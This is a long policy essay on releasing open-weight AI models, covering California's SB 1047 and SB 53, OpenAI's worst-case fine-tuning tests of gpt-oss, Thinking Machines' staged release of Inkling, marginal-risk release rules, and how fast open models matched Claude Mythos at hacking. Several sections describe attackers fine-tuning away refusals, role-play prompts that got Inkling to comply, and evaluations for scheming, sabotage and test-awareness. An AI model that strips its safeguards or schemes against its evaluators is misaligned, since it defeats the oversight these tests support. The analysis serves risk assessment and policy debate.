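Open developers had a better argument about liability. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a stranger removes the refusals and uses the model to do $600 million of damage to an electricity grid. Under the final bill, California's attorney general could have sued the company if it had not taken reasonable care to prevent this and its model had materially enabled the attack.

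A company that offered only hosted access could show that it had monitored its users and closed suspicious accounts, while one that had published the weights could show only what it did before release. Many open-source licences disclaim liability, but SB 1047 voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to the user. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10% of the model's computing costs ($10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train), and the attorney general could also seek damages.

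In their letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is only partly apt, because the bill concerned catastrophes that the model made materially easier, and a word processor adds very little to a kidnapper's abilities. But the three organisations were right that a developer cannot supervise people who run a model on their own machines, and that spying on them would harm their privacy.

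The bill was less clear than either side suggested about how far developers were responsible for volunteers' work. Read literally, its final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or someone had also combined the copy with other software. This would leave out many of the derivatives on Hugging Face. The omission may have been a drafting mistake, since another clause required the developer to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

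Andreessen Horowitz also argued that startups would soon cross the bill's thresholds. It cited three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, that had already passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the firm was counting the computing used to train models from scratch, and that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Its point that some startups raise well over $100 million for training was sounder, and those startups would have had fewer lawyers than Google or Meta.

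Supporters thought the bill required little that careful developers were not already doing. Wiener wrote that the leading companies' existing tests would largely satisfy it, but that competition would increasingly tempt them to cut corners. He had rejected proposals to require licences and to make developers automatically liable for damage. He argued that people could already sue a developer for negligence under California law, and that the bill would clarify what reasonable care involved. The bill also reserved a seat on its oversight board for a member of the open-source community and planned a public computing service called CalCompute, a smaller version of the kind of centre LAION had wanted. Mozilla and its co-signatories welcomed CalCompute but opposed much of the rest of the bill.

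Opponents of SB 1047 wanted the state to regulate harmful uses instead. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, made this case in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* and suggested bans on uses such as non-consensual deepfake pornography. Rules on use work well against a hospital or bank that deploys a model badly but, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, less well against an anonymous person with a copy of the weights. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the state would have to act before its release.

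SB 1047 would probably have prevented the open release of a dangerous model, since its developer could not rely on safeguards that others can remove. Wiener did not want to stop developers from publishing other models, but they might understandably have feared that a court would judge a model's danger differently in hindsight.

### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open source. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He argued that the focus on large models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

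Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave open developers the result they wanted, but a law based on his first objection might have covered far more of them than the bill would have. Few volunteers or academics will ever spend $100 million on training, but many build the small, specialised models that worried him. His second objection was closer to Ng's view.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish a report with each new model, whether they release its weights or only offer hosted access. SB 53 kept protections for whistleblowers and the plan for CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown duty, the annual audits and the ban on releasing a model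 that poses an unreasonable risk, so a company can publish a model's weights as soon as the required documents are ready.

### What r/LocalLLaMA's members thought of regulation

The members of r/LocalLLaMA in Lee and colleagues' small sample saw regulation mainly as a threat. They thought rules such as SB 1047's "kill switch" could not work with models that anyone can download. This objection no longer applied to the final version of the bill, but the researchers do not specify which version the members had in mind.

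Some members suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. They thought large developers used talk of safety to gain control over data and models. SB 1047 does not fit this suspicion well, because Andreessen Horowitz boasted that nearly every major AI developer and investor had objected to it. The bill could still have helped the largest companies, which can more easily afford auditors and lawyers, but they do not seem to have sought that advantage.

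Other members thought companies published weights partly to get ahead of the law. One wrote that "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is available everywhere. This is largely true of rules against possessing or running a model, as the copies of LLaMA and GPT-4chan had shown. But SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer before release, and the attorney general could have fined a large company regardless of how many copies existed. Releasing one model early also doesn't exempt the next one from a law. Still, if companies believed that early release protected them, a proposed restriction could make them publish sooner.

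The members' fear of a black market in models was not a strong objection to SB 1047, because the bill did not require sites like Hugging Face to remove anything and did not cover any model that people could download at the time.

### Effects on the pace of open release

The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop companies, which had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". Open releases also continued during those six months, with Vicuna coming out eight days after the letter and Llama 2 in July. These releases were compatible with what the institute had asked for, so they do not show whether open developers would have honoured a request to delay publication. In July 2026, employees of AI companies made another call to pace development.

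SB 1047 never took effect, so it could only have deterred developers in advance. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fear that companies like Meta would stop sharing their models to reduce their liability. Yet Meta published Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter version, in July 2024 while the bill was before the Assembly. A shorter delay could have gone unnoticed, because a company doesn't have to disclose that it spent two extra weeks on legal review.

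Better evidence that law can hold back an open release comes from Europe. In a letter opposing SB 1047, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), a member of Congress blamed Europe's precautionary rules for Meta's decision not to release its advanced multimodal models there. The decision may have had several causes, and Meta had reasons to blame regulation. Still, Meta kept a model out of a large market over rules that already applied, but published its largest model despite the prospect of SB 1047.

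## gpt-oss and Inkling: misuse tests before the weights are published

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic uses before release. The bill did not become law, but two American developers later ran such tests on open-weight models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, tested Inkling in 2026. Each trained a version of its own model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, then assessed how much danger this added beyond that of models people could already download.

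Before releasing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI tried to measure the worst an attacker could do with them, whereas with GPT-2 it had watched for misuse after each release.

### Two delays to gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model within the year. In June he delayed it, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, as ActuIA reports. In July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again because OpenAI needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to the statement quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Altman did not know how long that would take.

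Altman pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). A company deprecates a hosted model when it tells customers to stop using it and prepares to switch it off.

Gizmodo reported that the delay prompted questions among AI developers. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers of open models. OpenAI's hosted models were still months ahead, but people who wanted weights could use Chinese models while they waited.

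OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than it had planned in July.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

gpt-oss came in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and OpenAI concentrated its tests on the larger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach what OpenAI calls High capability, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

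Other developers of open models had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter the weights first. They imagined an attacker who had technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

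The researchers then did what such an attacker might do. They trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, and found that it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology training covered web searching and specialist material, including laboratory procedures to which the researchers had added mistakes. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the weights of these versions private.

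For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged below High. For the biology tests, they removed o3's refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted version. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### Results in biology

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
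|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in procedures that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |
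| SecureBio's tests, on average | Work with pathogens and molecular biology | Similar | Three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It beat the human experts' baseline of about 20% on Gryphon Free Response but stayed below their 54% on ProtocolQA, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to find the mistakes that make experiments fail.

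The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same web tools. Without web access, the released gpt-oss had an open-weight rival at or near its level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but did not significantly advance them.

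OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets to keep some of the knowledge out. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest when compared with o4-mini, a hosted model for which OpenAI had not halved the datasets. The result is disappointing for efforts to make open models safer through their training data, but it does not rule out the approach, since half of a large dataset may still teach a model most of what the whole contains. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, cites more recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training.

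### Results in cybersecurity

The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without help.

Wallace and colleagues suggest why. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals did not help. When given a web browser, the model ignored it 74% of the time. It failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, and more practice at hacking did not fix them.

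Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in published code could make that many, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study did not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities already available in open models. That omission was tolerable because every model failed on the simulated networks, but it would be serious if a model succeeded.

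### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

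METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, describes its task as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the work. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between drafts of the study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

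The reviewers therefore improved the experiment but had no say in the decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level. The model still received more scrutiny than most open-weight models had, and the published results allowed outsiders to dispute specific findings.

### Refusals and adoption

Users complained about the refusals of the released version of gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained it to refuse unsafe requests, and it scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it would not answer. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA already preferred models without refusals, so complaints were likely whichever requests OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

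OpenAI's own experiment supports part of their case. If a developer can train away nearly all of a model's refusals without making it less capable, skilled attackers can too, and they can share the result with unskilled people. Refusals still stop casual misuse by people who use the model unmodified, and they help businesses that don't want their chatbots to give dangerous advice. But they also annoy ordinary users who ask harmless questions about poisons and don't benefit from the refusals. In July 2026 Clark said that safeguards had been the hard part.

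OpenAI made the model easy to adopt in other ways. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. It also quantised the model before release, which volunteers usually have to do, so the larger version fits on one data-centre chip and the smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory.

OpenAI remained far behind Alibaba in downloads, though automatic downloads of Alibaba's small models exaggerate the gap. Download counts also cannot show whether the refusals or the three-week delay deterred anyone.

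### Inkling and a policy of stages

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026, with the weights free for anyone to download under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and sound. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company did not present Inkling as the strongest model available and hoped to attract businesses that wanted a model they could customise. Hugging Face welcomed the release in a post on its site.

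Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Thinking Machines published its larger model first, because it had finished testing that one. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Inkling*, that the company was holding back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested it too. The company released Inkling-Small on 30 July, 15 days after the larger model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about as long in August.

Thinking Machines explained its policy on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Before publishing weights, the company asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. The model's safety depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if somebody removes its safeguards. The ecosystem's readiness depends on factors such as whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have developed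 ways to use AI for defence.

If the answers are uncertain, the company can widen access in steps before it publishes the weights:

- Monitored hosted access lets people use the model while the company watches for abuse.
- Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt the model on the company's servers without receiving the weights.
- Access for vetted defenders lets security teams work with the model before attackers can.

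Thinking Machines doesn't set a length for any of these stages or require every model to pass through all of them. It intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each point. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because defenders who practise on an old model may learn little about the next one.

The company acknowledges that its policy faces a difficulty, because defenders need capable models to prepare, but giving more people access may also let in an attacker. For example, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards, although the company can at least see what they are doing and close their accounts. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage.

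The policy appeared after both models were out, so outsiders could not have held Thinking Machines to it when the company released them. A better test will come when the company wants to publish a model but has evidence that it should hold the model back.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

The company ran its own tests of harmful uses, studied what fine-tuning could bring out in the worst case, and gave four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined how Inkling responded to vulnerable people, including children, people at risk of suicide and people with eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

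Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the tests included versions with the refusals suppressed, but its safety section gives scores only for the released model. On FORTRESS, a test that uses harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals, Inkling scored 78%, slightly above the best of five other open models. Such scores are useful to a business that wants to deploy Inkling, but Wallace and colleagues had explained why they are little help in predicting what an attacker with the weights could do.

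The card also acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play, and advises businesses to add their own filters, which an attacker would leave out. Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Readers can check OpenAI's reasoning test by test in its documents, but on the most dangerous uses of Inkling, they mostly have to accept its developer's conclusion.

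### Marginal risk as a rule for release

Both developers relied on a marginal-risk rule. In its simplest form, the rule lets a developer publish a model if even a maliciously altered version would add little to the danger from models people can already download.

The rule's main strength is that it requires evidence. In 2019 OpenAI could list ways to misuse GPT-2 without showing how much the model would help. Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer has to justify either withholding or publishing a model by showing whether it adds risk. Assessments of that risk can also change. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people. By July 2026 Thinking Machines was using software flaws as its main example of the danger, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands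 of them.

Each developer's case has gaps when judged by the procedure that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. OpenAI described its imagined attacker in detail, compared gpt-oss with other models in biology and listed the uncertainties. But Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, which leaves out existing defences and how easily defenders could improve them. Thinking Machines asks directly about defences in its question about the ecosystem, but it published less evidence about its model than OpenAI did.

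Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their procedure offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds the model. The procedure also covers only risks that someone has already identified.

A more serious problem appears when many developers follow the rule in turn. Suppose the best open model scores 30% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, experts score 54%, and developers treat an increase of up to three points as immaterial. The experts' score comes from ProtocolQA, and the other numbers are invented.

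> score after n releases = starting score + n × largest increase that counts as immaterial

The first developer publishes a model that scores 33%, the second uses that as its baseline and publishes one that scores 36%, and the eighth reaches the experts' level. Every developer has applied the rule honestly, and none has taken a step it considered important. The overall increase is easier to miss in real tests because their results are imprecise. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some of their tests.

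The baseline changed during OpenAI's tests. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI's model was no safer than before, and it would have looked like a larger step if Moonshot and Alibaba had released theirs a few months later. OpenAI applied marginal risk correctly, since withholding gpt-oss would not have removed the Chinese models, but the case shows how one developer's release can make the next one easier to justify.

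*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones a slippery slope. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least disclose whether they are comparing a model with technology from before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. A baseline from before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, would not rise with each release, but it would count risks that a developer can no longer prevent by keeping its own model private.

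GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how a single careless company could lead many others to lower their standards at once, because some AI companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. With open weights, the effect would also be hard to reverse.

A fixed ceiling would limit the accumulation, and OpenAI's first question provided one, because the company's definition of High does not depend on what competitors have published. Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk, for the same reason. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so an open model slightly behind its hosted ones would soon have reached the ceiling.

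But a limit known only to the developer is weak protection. METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds or whether OpenAI will apply the same ones to its next open model.

Thinking Machines describes a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation, or accessibility could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. This is sensible because two models with the same test score may differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. However, it doesn't stop the accumulation, since the company still compared Inkling's overall risk with that of existing open models.

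The company's question about the ecosystem could be a stronger check on release, because defences do not improve just because somebody else has published a dangerous model. Thinking Machines would need to specify how much patching, or what rate of catching attacks, counts as ready. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would similarly let the same model pass or fail depending on how well society can cope with it at the time. It tells developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but it also sets no threshold, leaving that to their overall judgement.

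### A gate that keeps a mailing list

The same framework recommends lighter measures than a study like OpenAI's for open models well below the frontier, such as Apertus 1.5. Swiss public research institutions, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, built Apertus 1.5 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the data, code and training recipes. Before release, they tested the model by hand for misuse in areas such as weapons, hacking and disinformation.

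People who want Apertus 1.5 have to go through a gate on Hugging Face. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain that the gate records their agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the project send updates to the people who run the model. Apertus uses the gate mainly to contact users when something goes wrong, whereas Meta used one for LLaMA to choose who could have the weights.

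This takes users very little time. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets them share copies, so anyone who gets a quantised version from a volunteer may never hear about a fault.

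## Claude Mythos in 2026: how long a withheld capability stayed scarce

Anthropic normally sells hosted access to its Claude models. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited that access to organisations that would use the model to repair software, because it thought the model was too good at breaking into computers for a general release. An open-weight model with similar abilities was available about seven months later.

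### Project Glasswing

An attacker who wants to break into a computer usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner never intended. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could do both better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

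Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing at its launch. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

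The aim was to let defenders fix as much as possible before similar models reached people who would use them to attack. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. It also announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

The delay in releasing Claude Mythos follows the security profession's usual practice more closely than any other delay since GPT-2, because it gave software companies time to write patches.

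Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had good enough safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built such safeguards. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of that class, with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and outside groups had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours, but the short interval makes it hard to tell what standard the company had been waiting to meet. The public waited two months for hosted access to a model of this class, and Anthropic still did not release the weights.

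### How large the jump was

The delay could achieve little if other models were already as capable. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, was about three months ahead.

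Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several older tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an earlier model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms.

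A security company, AISLE, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder noted, however, that while every model flagged the faulty code from one operating system, only gpt-oss-120b and, to a limited extent, one Qwen model recognised the fixed code as safe. If a model flags both versions, a human still has to do most of the work. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

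So Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to write exploits. Attackers could already search for flaws with other models, but those models were much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack.

### How far behind the open models were

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate of the gap between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with no security training to that of an expert with ten years' experience. For each open model, the researchers then looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

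AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. The main one, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how far it got.

AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

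The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar result by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tests, so it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. CAISI then looked for the American model whose ability was closest to GLM-5.2's.

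Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later estimate that Epoch AI made with its own index. By then, the strongest open model was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
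| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's estimate of a four-month gap in June meant that open models had caught up with February's closed models. AISI warned against assuming that they would match April's by August, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had measured. On CAISI's exploit-writing test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

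### Kimi K3's eleven days

The next strong open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot offered hosted access on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model and published their results on 23 July, so people could read about its hacking abilities four days before they could download it.

The interval worked like a short staged release, but Moonshot AI had already fixed the date. Its *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face showed a countdown in hours and offered an email alert for when the weights arrived. It seems doubtful that a worrying result would have stopped the release.

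The institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and asks it to build the most powerful exploit it can for each. The best outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it for 20 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because ExploitBench gives credit for lesser results, such as crashing the browser.

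On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven.

### Why a gap on tests can mislead

Kimi K3's results show how a model can be close behind on knowledge and far behind on finishing a job. An attack with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack:

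> chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)³²

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 93% of the time completes it about 10% of the time. A test of single steps would make the two models look nearly equal. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can recover from mistakes.

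*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the same weakness. Irregular reported that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of its attack scenarios, but that the model completed none of its tasks on real software. It attributed the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic knowledge.

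Developers can also train models to do well on well-known tests. GLM-5.2 looked similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, but scored significantly lower on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private. Hardware widens the practical gap further, because many more people could download a model the size of Mythos than run it. In April, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that serving a model that large would take about 100 data-centre chips and cost $10,000 a day.

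Other differences make the practical gap smaller than the measured one. AISI and CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but an attacker who buys hosted access has to get past those safeguards and trust that the company isn't watching. For someone planning a crime, a weaker model on a private machine may be more useful than a stronger one whose use is recorded.

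Open models are also cheap enough to try repeatedly. AISI estimated that one long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts work better in a simulation than against a real bank, though, because AISI's network had no guards or alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

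### The first open model to catch up

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the first open-weight model at that level. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones, and neither model completed the hardest of the three.

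Anthropic had no plan to publish weights, so under the rule applied to GPT-2, the delay ended when a free substitute arrived. It lasted about seven to eight months, from 7 April to November. That is slightly longer than the 189 days before students published a replica of GPT-2, and far shorter than the 23 months Meta took to roughly match GPT-3.

It is also sooner than Epoch AI's trend suggests. If open models were 4 to 7 months behind the trend and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of it, an open model with the usual lag would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Either open developers sped up, or Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was closer to three months, the low end of Epoch AI's range. Differences between the tests may also explain part of the discrepancy.

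Closed competitors needed less time. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Closed developers also kept improving their models after open ones had caught up with Mythos. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every run they completed, the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network where AISI had planted no way in. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore still had an advantage in December, but no longer in the abilities that had alarmed Anthropic in April.

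### The June directive and GLM-5.2

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer that day to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

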